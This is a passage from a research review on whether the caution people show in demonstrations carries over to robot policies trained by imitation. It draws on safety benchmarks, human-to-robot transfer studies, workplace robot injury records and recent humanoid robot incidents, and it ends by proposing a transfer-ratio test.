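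The scoring makes the safety results hard to interpret. Moving a knife away from someone and stabbing them both count as unsafe, while a robot that never moves gets a perfect score. The scoring also helps explain the high rates of unsafe behavior before retraining, since these models normally respond to an instruction by moving.

A robot has to move near a person's hand to complete a handover. The tests include no harmless scenes with people, so the 0.5% in the hand category could mean that the model detects a threat or that it freezes whenever a hand is visible. Training may encourage freezing, because the editing software added hands only to the dangerous scenes. Any people in the ordinary DROID recordings would reduce this effect, but nobody has reported how many there are.

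### Learning norms or stating them

Researchers who want robots to learn norms from people argue that there are too many norms to write down. Baert and colleagues give the example of drivers leaving more space behind a truck, and propose inferring such rules from people who follow them. Two findings support this view. In SCAND, people rated the cloned policy as much more considerate than a planner without social rules. Planners with hand-written social rules came no closer to human paths than move_base did.

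The main difficulty is that norms depend on facts missing from the recordings. More video of friends standing 2.40 m or 3.36 m apart would not show which of them works in a hospital. More data may also not be the most urgent need, since *Ratatouille* doubled the real-world success rate using existing recordings.

The alternative is to state the norms in language and let a model work out how to apply them. "Offer the handle" covers knives and grippers that no demonstration has shown, and a team could change "keep right" to "keep left" without recording new demonstrations. RoboShackles provides some indirect support because its software used written definitions to decide which hazard suited each kitchen or table. However, people checked the results, and the paper does not report how often the software chose correctly. RANGER shows that explicit objectives can reduce collisions, but its objectives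 were mathematical rewards calculated from information that only the simulator had.

However, a model can have learned a norm from text and still move in a way that breaks it. OpenVLA, one of the 13 models in RoboShackles, is built on a language model trained on large amounts of text, yet it moved in 95.67% of the dangerous scenes. The test gave OpenVLA no safety rule, so the result does not show how well a stated norm would work. Even a stated norm has to be translated into a distance and a speed. "Don't hold hot drinks close to people" does not specify how close is too close, and the right distance changes when a person reaches for the drink.

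RANGER's results favour combining imitation with explicit objectives. Imitation gave the robot a workable way to move, and the objectives then corrected some of its behaviour towards people. At the table, a rule could require the robot to protect the man's arm, while recordings show how people usually move a mug around it.

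## What policies trained across bodies carry over

A team that wants a robot to hand someone coffee will probably start from a policy already trained on data from other robots, and perhaps from people. Since the Open X-Embodiment dataset was released in 2023, researchers have trained policies on several robots and found that skills can transfer between bodies, often with little more than a shared format for observations and actions. It is less clear whether the restraint people showed in the recorded demonstrations transfers with the skills.

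### People as one more body

Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, treated people as one more type of body to train on. They started with π0.5, a VLA already trained on data from many robots. People wore one camera on the head and one on each wrist, and recorded 14 hours of data for four tasks. Software tracked their hands and used the palm, middle finger and ring finger as the equivalent of a robot's gripper. The researchers then fine-tuned π0.5, training it further on a smaller dataset. Half of this data came from people in a new situation, and half from robots doing the most similar task already on record.

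| Task | Shown only by people | Score with robot data only | Score with human data added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack | A new kitchen | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser | A new bedroom | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing a table | New objects, such as kitchen tools | 53% | 63% |
| Packing eggs | Sorting them by colour | 57% | 78% |

The first two scores are success rates, the third is the share of objects put in the right place, and the fourth is sorting accuracy. Each comes from 20 to 40 runs. Without the human recordings, the robot could pack eggs but chose between the two cartons at random.

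The gains from human recordings depended on how varied the earlier robot training had been. Kareer and colleagues repeated the experiment with models that had seen from 0% to 100% of the combinations of scene and task in their robot data. Adding human recordings did not help at 0% and 25%. It helped a lot at 75% and above, and most when the earlier training also included other kinds of robot. On the dresser task, human data did not help at levels up to 50% and may have made the policy worse.

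Kareer and colleagues also compared how the models represented human and robot recordings internally. With little earlier training, the two formed separate clusters, and with more varied training they overlapped. The researchers think this overlap makes the transfer possible. Overlap and scores rose together, but the researchers did not vary either one separately.

Human data had much the same effect as data from a different robot. For clearing the table, 400 demonstrations from another type of arm also improved the score, but neither source was as effective as data from the target robot.

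None of the four scores measures safety. The robot earns a point for each egg it places in the correct carton, and the scoring rule includes no penalty for cracks. The robot also had no direct way to copy people's grip on the eggs. It is hard to tell from video how far a hand is open around an object, so the human data contained no gripper actions, and the policy learned when to open and close the gripper from robot data alone.

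The policy for the two tidying tasks first writes a short command, such as "pick up the spice bottle", and then turns it into movement. Both stages needed human data. When only the first stage had it, the robot sometimes responded to that command by picking up a bottle already on the tray. A precaution could fail in the same way if the first stage wrote "go around his arm" and the second had never learned the movement.

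### Which parts of an action transfer

*EgoStudy* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured separately how much human video helps a model predict a robot's wrist position, wrist rotation and fingertip pose. The study kept the amount of robot training fixed and varied the human video from 1% to 100% of about 1,850 hours. It tested a VLA and a world-action model, which predicts future video frames as well as actions.

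After training on all the human video, the error in wrist position fell by 20.2% for the VLA and 18.8% for the world-action model on recordings from a real two-handed robot. On a simulated humanoid, it fell by 14.6% and 9.6%. Wrist rotation and fingertip pose did not improve consistently. After further training on robot data, the success rate on simulated kitchen tasks rose from 38.3% to 43.8% for the VLA and from 39.6% to 45.4% for the world-action model.

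Yuan and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. Hand-tracking errors can hide a small turn of the wrist more easily than a long reach, and human and robot hands may need different adjustments to keep hold of an object.

Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EXE*, built this distinction into their method. It converts wrist position into codes from a list of 64 shared by people and robots. Rotation, fingers and grippers get separate lists for each body. The model learns to predict the shared codes from human and robot recordings, but the body-specific codes only from robot recordings.

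The method raised success from 52.0% to 56.6% on a simulated humanoid with dexterous hands. Success reached 76.2% on a simulated two-armed robot with grippers, but the paper gives the comparison figure as 66.8% in one place and 73.2% in another, so the gain could be 9.4 or 3.0 percentage points. A real robot swept up rubbish in 8 of 10 attempts with the method and 6 of 10 without it.

The three studies differ in method, but wrist position is the part of human movement that they all use successfully. The last column of the table applies their results to the handover, which none of them tested.

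| Part of the action | Kareer and colleagues | Yuan and colleagues | Cai and colleagues | Restraint at the table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrist position | Learned from people and robots | Improves with more human video | Shared between bodies | The detour around the man's arm |
| Wrist rotation | Learned from people and robots | No consistent improvement | Separate for each body | Keeping the mug level |
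| Fingers or gripper | Learned from robots only | No consistent improvement | Separate for each body | A grip that neither slips nor crushes |

The woman's detour is therefore the most likely of these restraints to transfer to the robot. But her 30 cm gap may be too small for a robot that needs 60 cm to stop, so copying her path more accurately would not make the handover safe.

Her pace is less likely to transfer. In their main experiments, Yuan and colleagues had the model predict positions spread evenly over each recorded action, however long it lasted. A 1.5-second pass and a 3-second pass can therefore produce identical training targets. If she slows down near the man, the targets preserve that relative change but not her actual speed.

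The 1,850 hours came from about 18,000 hours of raw video, and the selection favoured complete actions with a recognisable goal and a visible result. It would probably exclude a clip of someone who reaches for a pan, feels the heat and gives up.

EXE could lose even the detour, because it also pulls human and robot movements closer together in the shared list when their written instructions are similar. Cai and colleagues give the example of a person who grasps a cup from above and a robot that grasps it from the side. But a person's detour around a man's arm and a robot's straight pass could both have the instruction "pass him the coffee". Training would then push the model to treat the two movements as similar, although only the detour protects the man.

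### Where people grip and where robots can

The shape of the hand also determines which parts of an object a robot can hold. Yaseen and colleagues used a dataset in which people had marked where a hand could grasp or wrap around household objects. A simulated robot arm tried five approaches to each marked point. The point counted as usable if at least one attempt reached it, closed the gripper without a collision and lifted the object stably.

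Many of the marked regions failed. The 85 mm gripper could hold only one of three mugs. The 140 mm gripper could hold all three, but neither could hold a pitcher about 145 mm across. Giving the model a description of the robot improved the overlap between predicted and usable regions by only 1.18 percentage points. But the two robots differed only in how wide their grippers opened, so this was a narrow test.

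The study measured whether a grasp is possible, not whether it is safe, but attempting an impossible grasp can be hazardous. A gripper too narrow for a full mug may push the mug across the table instead of closing around it.

### Safety scores of trained policies

*SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) scored the safety of 24 policies, most of which had learned their tasks by imitation, on tasks that researchers already use to compare success rates. Eighteen policies worked at a simulated table in the LIBERO benchmark and nine in simulated kitchens in RoboCasa-365, with three appearing in both. The benchmark checks each run against up to eight limits.

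| What the score checks | Limit |
|---|---|
| Force between the arm and furniture | 200 newtons |
| Force between the held object and furniture | 200 newtons |
| Highest force at any contact | 200 newtons |
| Movement of objects that are not part of the task | 5 mm |
| Tilt of an object while the robot carries it | 15° |
| Downward slip of an object in the grip | 2 cm |
| Torque at any of the arm's joints | 87 newton-metres |
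| Contact between parts of the arm | None |

A limit applies only where it makes sense for the task. Putting a bottle in a wine rack requires tilting it, for example, so the tilt limit does not apply there. For each limit that does apply, the score finds the smallest margin during the run:

ρ = min over t of (limit − s(t))

Here s(t) is the measured value at time t. The run is unsafe if any margin falls below zero. SafeManip, a related benchmark, records only whether a run broke a rule, but Fan and colleagues also measure by how much. For contact force, the severity is

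d = min(1, max(0, −ρ) / 200)

A peak of 201 newtons gives a severity of 0.005, 300 newtons gives 0.5, and anything from 400 newtons upwards gives 1.

Fifteen of the tabletop policies succeeded in more than 90% of their runs but broke at least one limit in 18% to 28%. The two that had also learned by trial and error were no safer than the others. In the kitchens, each policy broke a limit in 38% to 56% of its successful runs. π0.5, the model that Kareer and colleagues built on, succeeded in 96.6% of its tabletop runs and broke a limit in 22.4%. This version was not trained on their extra human data.

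More capable policies were not necessarily safer. Among five kitchen policies tested from the same starting conditions, success rates ranged from 43.1% to 81.9%, but the share of runs that stayed within all limits only varied from 48.9% to 52.0%. The most successful policy also had the most runs that succeeded but broke a limit.

### What the limits leave out

Fan and colleagues based their 200-newton limit, a stand-in, on the human contact limits in ISO/TS 15066. But unlike some of the RoboShackles images, their scenes contain no people, so the force always acts on furniture, objects or the robot itself. A robot that presses on a cupboard with 250 newtons breaks the limit even if it only scratches the paint. Pressing with 190 newtons is within the limit, although the same force on a trapped forearm would exceed the 160 newtons that ISO/TS 15066 allows.

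The results also depend heavily on where the force limit lies. The table gives averages across all the policies, with the other limits unchanged.

| Force limit | Tabletop runs within all limits | Kitchen runs within all limits |
|---|---|---|
| 100 newtons | 60.9% | 26.3% |
| 200 newtons | 78.1% | 49.1% |
| 500 newtons | 87.0% | 76.8% |

Many force violations were very short. At the table, the typical one lasted a single control step, or 0.05 seconds, and simulators do not reproduce such brief impacts accurately. When Fan and colleagues counted only forces that stayed above the limit for at least two steps, the fifteen tabletop policies still broke a limit in 10% to 22% of runs. In the kitchens, 26% to 46% of successful runs were unsafe.

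The simulation recorded no violations of the slip limit, which applied only at the table, but objects did slip in a small test on a real arm. The researchers trained a policy on 200 teleoperated demonstrations of putting packages in a box, then judged 40 runs from video. The package slid or fell too early in 6 of the 28 runs in which the robot lifted it. Four of these six runs still counted as successes because the package ended up in the box.

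Some violations may come from the task itself. When moving an object from a kitchen drawer to the counter, every policy broke a limit in every successful run. The task may be impossible in the simulator without a hard contact, or all the policies may have learned the same rough technique. Scoring the human demonstrations would help distinguish these explanations.

### The missing score for the demonstrations

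A policy may score low on safety because its demonstrators showed little or no restraint, rather than because training lost it. π0.5 broke a limit in about 22% of its tabletop runs. Judging whether training lost any restraint requires knowing how often the demonstrations broke the same limits. The values in the first column below are invented.

| Demonstrations that broke a limit | Policy runs that broke a limit | Likely explanation |
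|---|---|---|
| 2% | 22% | The policy did not learn most of the restraint |
| 22% | 22% | The policy copied what it was shown |
| 40% | 22% | The policy is more careful than its demonstrators |

Fan and colleagues report results for each policy and each limit, but no scores for the demonstrations. Kareer, Yuan and Cai and their colleagues did not score safety. These studies therefore don't show how much restraint, if any, was lost between the recordings and the robot.

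The demonstrations may be a source of the problem. LIBERO's data come from teleoperation (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, *LIBERO-Safety*, 2026). The demonstrators were steering a simulated arm, so they could not get hurt and nothing they hit would break. In the light-bulb simulation, operators who could not feel the contact squeezed much too hard. LIBERO's operators may likewise have seen no reason to avoid nudging a plate by 6 mm, which is enough to exceed the displacement limit.

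The test on the real arm would be an easy place to start. Reviewers could score the 200 training videos by the criteria they used for the policy's 40 runs. If the operators rarely dropped a package, the policy's slips would suggest that it failed to learn from them, but if they dropped packages just as often, the policy may only have copied them.

Even that comparison would cover only one body, because the operators steered the same arm that the policy later controlled. The comparison could not show what happens when the movement comes from a human hand.

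### Whether safe examples are enough

One way around the missing score is to train only on demonstrations known to be safe. Cui and colleagues built a dataset of 19,664 collision-free demonstrations for 40 simulated tasks. The tasks cover grasping objects by a suitable part, working with a simulated person, avoiding clutter on a table, and moving around a hand holding something.

The demonstrations are not recordings of human movement. For each task, a person set a few key positions of the gripper relative to the object. Planning software then worked out the motion between them, subject to the condition

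A(x(t)) ∩ O = ∅ for all t

A(x(t)) is the space that the robot and anything it holds occupy at time t, and O is the space that the obstacles occupy. The condition requires that the two never overlap. The software produced 500 candidates per task, or 20,000 in all, and people checked them and removed 336.

Cui and colleagues fine-tuned VLAs on these safe examples and tested eight models on physical safety. More varied training led to safer movements, but poorly planned paths and mistakes in linking instructions to the scene still limited the models' success at the task.

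The demonstrations contained no collisions, so these policies cannot have copied a collision from them. The dataset is therefore useful for studying how well policies learn from safe data. It does not test transfer from people, because the planner computed every motion for the robot's own body.

The examples also lack most of the precautions a careful person would add. The planner's condition sets no minimum distance, so paths that clear a hand by a millimetre and by 30 cm both satisfy it. The condition also treats the hand like any other obstacle.

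Fan and colleagues tested more directly whether imitating safe runs makes a policy safer. They ran π0.5 1,600 times in total across ten tabletop tasks. It succeeded in 1,577 runs, but 202 of these broke a limit, nearly always because the robot moved another object by more than 5 mm. The researchers then trained new versions of the policy on different selections of these runs.

Most versions simply imitated the selected runs. Another method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), used pairs of successful runs from the same starting position, one safe and one unsafe. It minimises

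log(1 + exp(β[(L(safe) − L₀(safe)) − (L(unsafe) − L₀(unsafe))])) + λL(safe)

L is the policy's error in reproducing a run's actions, L₀ is the original policy's error on the same run, and β and λ are fixed weights. The first term falls as the policy gets better at reproducing the safe run relative to the unsafe one, compared with the original policy. The second term is the ordinary imitation loss on the safe run.

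| Further training | Runs within all limits | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 99.5% |
| Imitating successful runs, safe or not | 84.0% | 99.0% |
| Imitating safe successful runs | 86.0% | 99.0% |
| Imitating the safe runs with the widest margins | 86.5% | 98.5% |
| Imitating safe runs, mostly from the two least safe tasks | 88.0% | 99.5% |
| Comparing safe and unsafe runs (DPO, average of three) | 90.8% | 98.7% |

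Imitating safe runs raised the safety score by 1 to 3 percentage points, while comparing safe and unsafe runs raised it by almost 6. This fits the earlier argument about choice sets. A safe run alone does not show which details made it safe, but an unsafe run from the same starting position narrows the possibilities.

The evidence is still limited. Each version was tested in 200 runs, so one percentage point is two runs. The three DPO versions scored 88.5%, 89.5% and 94.5%, and the lowest was barely better than the best imitation result. The method also needs both kinds of run to compare, and in one task the policy never succeeded safely from three of the starting positions.

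Human demonstrations usually have the opposite problem. For the handover, a useful pair of recordings would both show the man getting his coffee, one with the mug going around his forearm and the other with it passing over his skin, but the woman will only ever record the first.

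## What robot injury records show

Most safety scores for trained policies come from simulations without people. Injury records describe harm to real people, and they show which injuries occur when a strong machine keeps moving where a person would probably have held back. However, the records mostly concern conventional industrial robots, which usually repeat a fixed program, and seldom include the cause of the robot's motion, so they cannot show that a robot hurt someone because it had not learned a human demonstrator's restraint.

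### Injuries and deaths at work

*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders et al., 2024) found 77 robot-related accidents in the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) Severe Injury Reports for 2015 to 2022. Of these, 54 involved stationary robots and caused 66 injuries, mainly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. The other 23 involved mobile robots and caused 27 injuries, mainly fractures of the legs and feet.

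Compensation claims also cover milder injuries. In *Robot‐Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026) searched the claims of a state insurer that covers about two thirds of Ohio's workers. They used keywords such as "robot" and "cobot" and found 2,399 candidates. Three reviewers read the one-to-three-sentence account attached to each claim and confirmed 1,076 as robot-related. About 85% of these were minor claims, with at most seven days off work. Contact with objects and equipment caused 57.9% of the claims, overexertion and similar strains 20.6%, and falls, slips and trips 10.6%.

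*Robot‐related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) identified 41 deaths through a similar keyword search of the national census of fatal work injuries. In 32 of them, the robot made contact with the person while moving under its own power. At least 24 people died during maintenance, often while clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. Most of the deaths appeared to involve traditional industrial robots.

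Yearly claims in Ohio fell by 51% over the period. Suresh and colleagues suggest that new safety standards and better technology contributed. They did not adjust for the number of robots or the hours people spent near them. If Ohio's factories were adding robots, as factories were worldwide, claims per robot fell by more than 51%. But the data end in 2020, when the pandemic temporarily closed many factories, which may exaggerate the decline. Claims in manufacturing fell from 68 in 2001 to 23 in 2020. Claims in services rose from 6 to 8, too small a change to indicate a trend.

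Many of the Ohio claims have nothing to do with how a robot moves. The robot had no power in 202 of them, so a more careful policy would have made no difference. In 165, the worker bumped into something. Claims in which an object struck or trapped the worker are more relevant, but they make up only 41% of the total, and the object may not always have been the robot.

The study also classes 75.7% of the claims as collaborative. That category includes applications such as welding and material handling, which conventional robots also do, so the robots in these claims were not necessarily designed to touch people. For more than half of the claims, the reviewers could not tell whether the robot was in a cage.

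All three studies cover only people at work, so their records would not include a robot spilling coffee on the man at his own table.

### Would a person have stopped?

*Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee*, by Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin (1986), describes one death in unusual detail. In July 1984, a hydraulic robot was moving metal castings from a die-casting machine to a press in a cycle of about a minute. An operator with 15 years of experience entered the robot's working area, possibly to clear scrap metal from the floor with an air hose. The rear of the robot swung and pinned him against a steel pole that the company had installed to limit erratic movements of the arm.

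A colleague found him after hearing the hose hiss for 10 to 15 minutes. The robot had stalled but was still pressing on his chest because its controller kept driving it along the programmed path. Co-workers tried and failed to move it with its hand-held programming unit. The director of manufacturing freed him with a unit from another robot, but the man died five days later.

The coroner saw no signs of crushing, and X-rays showed no damage to bones or internal organs. How long the robot pressed on him may therefore have mattered more than the force of the first impact, although there was no autopsy.

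The investigators did not ask whether a person doing the robot's job would have stopped, so what follows is inferred from their account. Someone who backed into a colleague would almost certainly have felt him and moved away, because people are expected not to hurt each other. Even a person who didn't notice would have struggled to keep up the pressure for ten minutes. Limited strength and fatigue would have made the person stop, but the hydraulic robot had no equivalent of either.

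The table applies the same question to four shorter accounts, and its last two columns are also inferences. Layne summarises the car plant and forklift deaths, Sanderson and colleagues summarise the death in Japan, and Suresh and colleagues summarise the hand injury.

| Accident | Would a person in the robot's place have stopped? | Source of restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Car plant, US, 1979: a robot arm that retrieved parts struck a worker and carried on working. Nobody found the victim for 30 minutes. | Yes, at the first contact, though perhaps too late to save the victim | Social norm |
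| Laser-guided forklift, US: a worker was removing debris from it when it started again and crushed the worker. | Probably, because a driver who had stopped would have known that someone was clearing the debris | Social norm |
| Welding robot, Japan: a worker started it while a colleague was still within its reach, and it pushed him into a fixture. | Probably, if a human welder had been doing the job, but the person who started the robot did not know he was there | Social norm |
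| Automated guided vehicle, Ohio: a worker reached underneath for a safety switch, and a wheel ran over his hand. | Uncertain, because someone pushing a cart might not have seen the hand | Social norm; perhaps limited strength, if the cart was hard to push over an obstacle |

A social norm appears in every row because the person at risk was never the one making the movement. Bodily fragility would have done little to prevent these injuries, since none of the movements would obviously have hurt a person making them.

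These answers probably make people seem safer than they are. Human forklift drivers also run over colleagues, but a search for robot accidents leaves those cases out. A robot without a sensor that detects people cannot stop for them, whatever its program contains, so the robots in the older cases may have lacked perception more than restraint. A policy that receives camera images has at least some of the information it would need to stop for people.

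Factories mostly deal with the problem by keeping people away from moving robots. Layne recommends guarded cells, a complete power shutdown and locks on the power supply during maintenance. After the 1984 death, the company replaced its safety rails with a fence. Sanderson and colleagues also proposed software, which one American manufacturer had already developed, that reverses the robot when it meets an obstruction. Such software could be useful in a robot that has to pass someone a mug and so can't be fenced off.

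### Kicks at public shows

Humanoid robots have recently begun to perform close to the public, often without a fence. On 1 June 2026, one kicked a boy in the stomach during a martial arts show at an amusement park in Urumqi, in China's Xinjiang region. According to the Hong Kong broadcaster TVB News' *China robot attack on a boy mid-show* (2026), he was not seriously injured, and his parents went to the police. 中国新闻周刊's *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026), an article in the magazine China Newsweek, describes a spinning kick in front of many children watching from close by, with no rigid barrier.

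The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536* lists the robot as a likely Unitree G1 and states that the exact cause of the kick has not been established. The parents alleged that staff were controlling the robot, according to RT en Español's *Robot humanoide golpea a un niño con una brutal patada voladora* (2026).

It is not known whether the kick came from human data. *Tesla Optimus Bot*, from heise online, explains that Unitree uses retargeted motion-capture recordings of people for the G1. That makes a human origin plausible, but it is not evidence about this show.

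A human performer would normally have stayed out of range of the children or stopped the kick short, again because of a social norm. A recording of someone practising alone would show neither. If an operator triggered the kick, the children's safety may have depended entirely on the operator's judgement.

An earlier case gives clearer evidence of an operator's mistake. On 12 November 2025, a robot kicked a five-year-old girl in the face during her kindergarten's visit to a science museum in Xiangyang, Hubei province. She needed three stitches and lost four milk teeth, two of them during later treatment.

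*5岁女童科技馆看表演遭机器人踢中面部，四颗牙齿脱落* (紫牛新闻, 2026) reports that a robot at a science museum kicked a five-year-old girl in the face and that she lost four teeth. Her mother, who watched the museum's security footage, said that staff steered the robot towards the children, and that it then took two steps forward, raised a leg and spun round while her daughter stood still. The museum said that the robot was rehearsing, not giving a scheduled show, and that its operator had misjudged the safe distance. The mother objected that there had been no barrier, warning line or attendant.

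Local authorities gave the same explanation as the museum, according to 羊城晚报's *宇树机器人踢掉女孩牙齿，涉事方回应：已与家属达成和解* (2026). The company that ran the show reached a settlement with the family and confirmed that Unitree made the robot.

A person who kicks knows how far their own leg reaches and can pull it back if a child steps forward. Someone operating a robot by remote control has to judge the reach of a different body from several steps away.

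Operators may also have little training. Huang Nan, who manages operations at another amusement park, told China Newsweek that a complete beginner can easily learn to operate a robot remotely and that the industry has no common safety standard. Huang's park bans large, fast movements while robots interact with children and clears the area before any big move. The same article cites an estimate that China's robot rental market will grow from about 1 billion yuan in 2025 to more than 10 billion in 2026.

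Other reports give less detail. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *Humanoid Robot Injures Child During Dance Performance in Shaanxi* (2026) describes a dancing robot that struck a child in the face with its arm in a shopping mall and then continued its routine. The summary attributes this partly to a malfunction. But a robot that cannot detect people may keep dancing after hitting someone even without a malfunction, much as the arm in the car plant kept retrieving parts.

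Another AI-generated summary, OECD's *Humanoid Robot Demonstrations in China Lead to Injury and Safety Concerns* (2026), reports that a humanoid collided with and injured an elderly spectator in Chengdu. The technology site Futurism describes a G1 that lost its balance in front of a crowd, thrashed its limbs on the ground and hit a man in the nose. In that case, the hazard came from the fall and the thrashing that followed rather than from the routine.

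Newer robots could do more damage with the same mistake. Unitree advertises its H2-X, unveiled in October 2026, as able to kick in a car door. *Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo* (Global Times, 2026) reports that the robot lost part of a leg in a failed side flip at a kung fu demonstration a day after the unveiling.

### A kick copied from a person

In one documented case, the movement definitely came from a human. In a video shared in December 2025, a G1 copied the movements of an engineer in a motion-capture suit in real time. When he kicked, the robot's matching kick hit him in the groin. Lam (2025), in *Elon Musk laughs as rival Chinese humanoid robot kicks its teleoperator*, writes that the robot mirrored the engineer exactly and hit him because both were facing the same way. Notebookcheck reports instead that the robot missed a turn but still carried out the next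 kick.

The Asia Business Daily reported a third explanation, a delay between recognising a movement and copying it. Developers might cut this delay to about 0.1 seconds, but a foot moving at 5 m/s would still travel half a metre before the robot began to copy a change in the engineer's movement.

The engineer could not kick himself in the groin, so his movement needed no limit to prevent it. The robot made the same movement from a different position, with the engineer in its path. A human sparring partner in that position would have seen him and held back.

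When the engineer dropped to his knees in pain, the robot copied his posture too. It felt no pain and had no information that it had just hurt someone.

This case shows how a harmless human movement can become harmful when a robot reproduces it from another position. The robot was copying a person live, so the case is not evidence about what a trained policy learns from a set of demonstrations.

The record of the event is also inconsistent. The OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025) lists about twenty press articles with an automatic assessment of each. In most of the assessments of articles about the kick, it is classified as an incident that harmed someone, but in one it is classified only as a hazard because the article mentioned no injury. A count of humanoid injuries based on such entries would partly depend on how journalists described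 each event.

### The Figure AI lawsuit

The best-known legal case about humanoid safety concerns a dismissal, not an injury. Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the American robot maker Figure AI, sued the company in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025. *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reports his claim that Figure dismissed him days after he raised safety concerns with its executives. He also claims he warned them that the robots could fracture a human skull (Ngo, *Engineer says he was fired*, 2025).

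The complaint also alleges that impact tests on a model called F.02 produced more than twice the force needed to break an adult's skull, as Robotics and Automation News (2025) reports. It further alleges that a malfunctioning robot punched a steel refrigerator door and narrowly missed an employee. Futurism reports that the gash in the door was a quarter of an inch deep, while Robotics and Automation News, citing Futurism, reports three quarters of an inch.

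These are one side's claims. The reports date from the week of the filing and contain no court findings. Even if the allegations are all true, they don't suggest that the robot learned the punch from a person. The tests would still show how hard F.02 can hit, which matters for any policy that runs on it.

The refrigerator illustrates a source of restraint that was missing from the factory accidents. A person who punched a steel door hard enough to gash it would probably break their hand, so people avoid such punches, and few are strong enough to do that much damage anyway. Those limits would also protect a colleague standing next to the door.

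### What the records would need to include

Sanders and colleagues call for more structured and detailed accounts in OSHA's reports. For investigating whether a robot lost the restraint that people show, the most useful addition would be whether its motion came from a fixed program, a remote operator, live copying of a person or a learned policy. For a learned policy, investigators would also need the demonstrations, to check whether the people in them had avoided the movement that caused the injury.

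Robot logs could supply some of this, but outsiders may have trouble getting them. The mother in Xiangyang told 紫牛新闻 that the family had repeatedly asked for the robot's operating log, the operator's training records and the investigation report. More than nine months after the accident, they had received none of them.

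## How the transfer of safety could be tested

Unlike injury records, a controlled test could show whether a robot has lost a restraint that people had. The following one is a proposal. Researchers have run parts of it, but apparently not the whole sequence:

1. Score the human demonstrations with the same safety checks that will later score the robot.
2. Run pairs of scenes that differ in one hazard, and compare how much the person and the robot change their behaviour.
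3. Change one property of the robot at a time.
4. Remove the demonstrator's reason for holding back, and see whether the restraint remains.

### Scoring people and robots with the same checks

Part of the scoring already exists. *SAFEMANIP* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) provides 20 safety rules for simulated robots and software monitors that check whether the robots follow them throughout a run. Many rules concern the order of events. For example, a robot that has touched raw meat must go through a cleaning step before it picks up ready-to-eat food. Checking only the final scene would miss a violation of this rule.

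In simplified form, the rule for holding an object is

□(grasped → (stable U released))

where □ means "at every moment", → means "if, then" and U means "until". Once the robot has grasped the mug, its hold must stay stable until it lets go. After a violation, the monitor resets when the robot recovers, so it can count a second slip in the same run.

A robot can avoid dropping a mug by never lifting it, so Huang and colleagues divide the number of violations by the number of times a rule applied. One slip in 5 grasps gives a rate of 0.2, while three slips in 60 grasps give 0.05.

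They also ran the monitors on the human demonstrations used for training, mainly to check for false alarms. The table shows the share of rule checks that ended in a violation.

| Benchmark | Human demonstrations | Trained policies |
|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa365 | 0.73% | 6.6% |
| LIBERO | 0.10% | 0.8% |

A human reviewer examined all 81 violations in the demonstrations and 19 checks that had passed, and agreed with the monitors every time.

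The policies broke the rules eight to nine times as often as the operators, which suggests that training failed to pass on some of the operators' care. But the comparison probably overstates the loss. All the demonstrations were successful, while the policies sometimes failed, and their failed runs had 1.7 to 7 times as many violations per opportunity as their successful ones. Comparing only successful runs would be fairer. The operators were also steering a simulated robot, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of changing from a human body to a robot's.

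These monitors would need changes before they could score a handover. To filter out simulator noise, they tolerate forbidden contact for up to 20 frames, or one second. *Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) estimates that a collision between a soft-skinned robot and a bucket lasts 20 to 30 milliseconds, so the monitors could miss a blow to the man's arm.

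The monitors also read exact positions and contacts from the simulator. At a real table, a team would need motion capture to track the mug and the man's arm. If the checks are defined in terms of the mug rather than the robot's joints, they can also score the woman's bare-handed pass.

### The transfer ratio

Suppose the woman carries the mug past an empty chair at 0.8 m/s and past the man at 0.4 m/s, so she slows by 50%. A robot trained on her recordings slows from 0.8 to 0.72 m/s, or 10%. The transfer ratio, a measure proposed here, is the robot's relative change divided by the human's:

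T = [(R₀ − R₁) / R₀] / [(H₀ − H₁) / H₀]

R is the robot's speed and H is the human's, where 0 marks the scene without the hazard and 1 marks the scene with it. In this example, T = 0.10/0.50 = 0.2, so the robot reproduces a fifth of her slowing. A ratio of 1 means the robot slows by the same proportion as she does, and a negative ratio means it speeds up near the man.

The formula also works for behaviour that increases near a hazard. If the woman widens her gap from 10 to 30 cm and the robot widens its gap from 10 to 14 cm, the changes are 200% and 40%, and the ratio is again 0.2.

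The man is an obstacle as well as a person, so a team needs another comparison besides the empty chair, such as a box of his size placed in it. If the woman slows just as much for the box, she may only be trying not to hit anything with the mug.

Other differences between the scenes could distort the result. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026), a benchmark that varies the scene, the command and the camera image separately, found that changes to the scene or image reduced safety far more than ordinary changes in the command's wording. If the lighting changes when the man sits down, the lighting could cause a poor score.

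If the pair is a full and an empty mug, the team should first check that people handle the two differently. In *From Movement Kinematics to Object Properties* (Lastrico, Carfi and colleagues, 2021), volunteers moved brim-full and dry glasses in three settings. The full glasses took longer to move to and from shelves and around columns on a table, but the times did not differ significantly when people moved the glasses about 40 cm across an open table.

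In that last setting, the human change is close to zero, so the ratio is meaningless. If a person slows by 1% and a robot by 2%, the ratio is 2, although both changes may be noise.

A team should not let an untested robot carry hot coffee past the man, but the woman may be less careful with a dummy because it cannot be burned. The team could record her carrying lukewarm coffee past a real person, then test the robot with a lifelike dummy. It would then have to check, perhaps with an empty mug at low speed, that the robot reacts to the dummy as it does to a person.

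### Measuring harm as well

A ratio of 1 can still be unsafe for a heavier robot. Suppose the robot slows to 0.4 m/s, just as the woman does, and then traps the man's forearm against the table. In the spring model used earlier for ISO/TS 15066, the trapped arm has to absorb all the moving energy, and the peak force is

F = v√(km)

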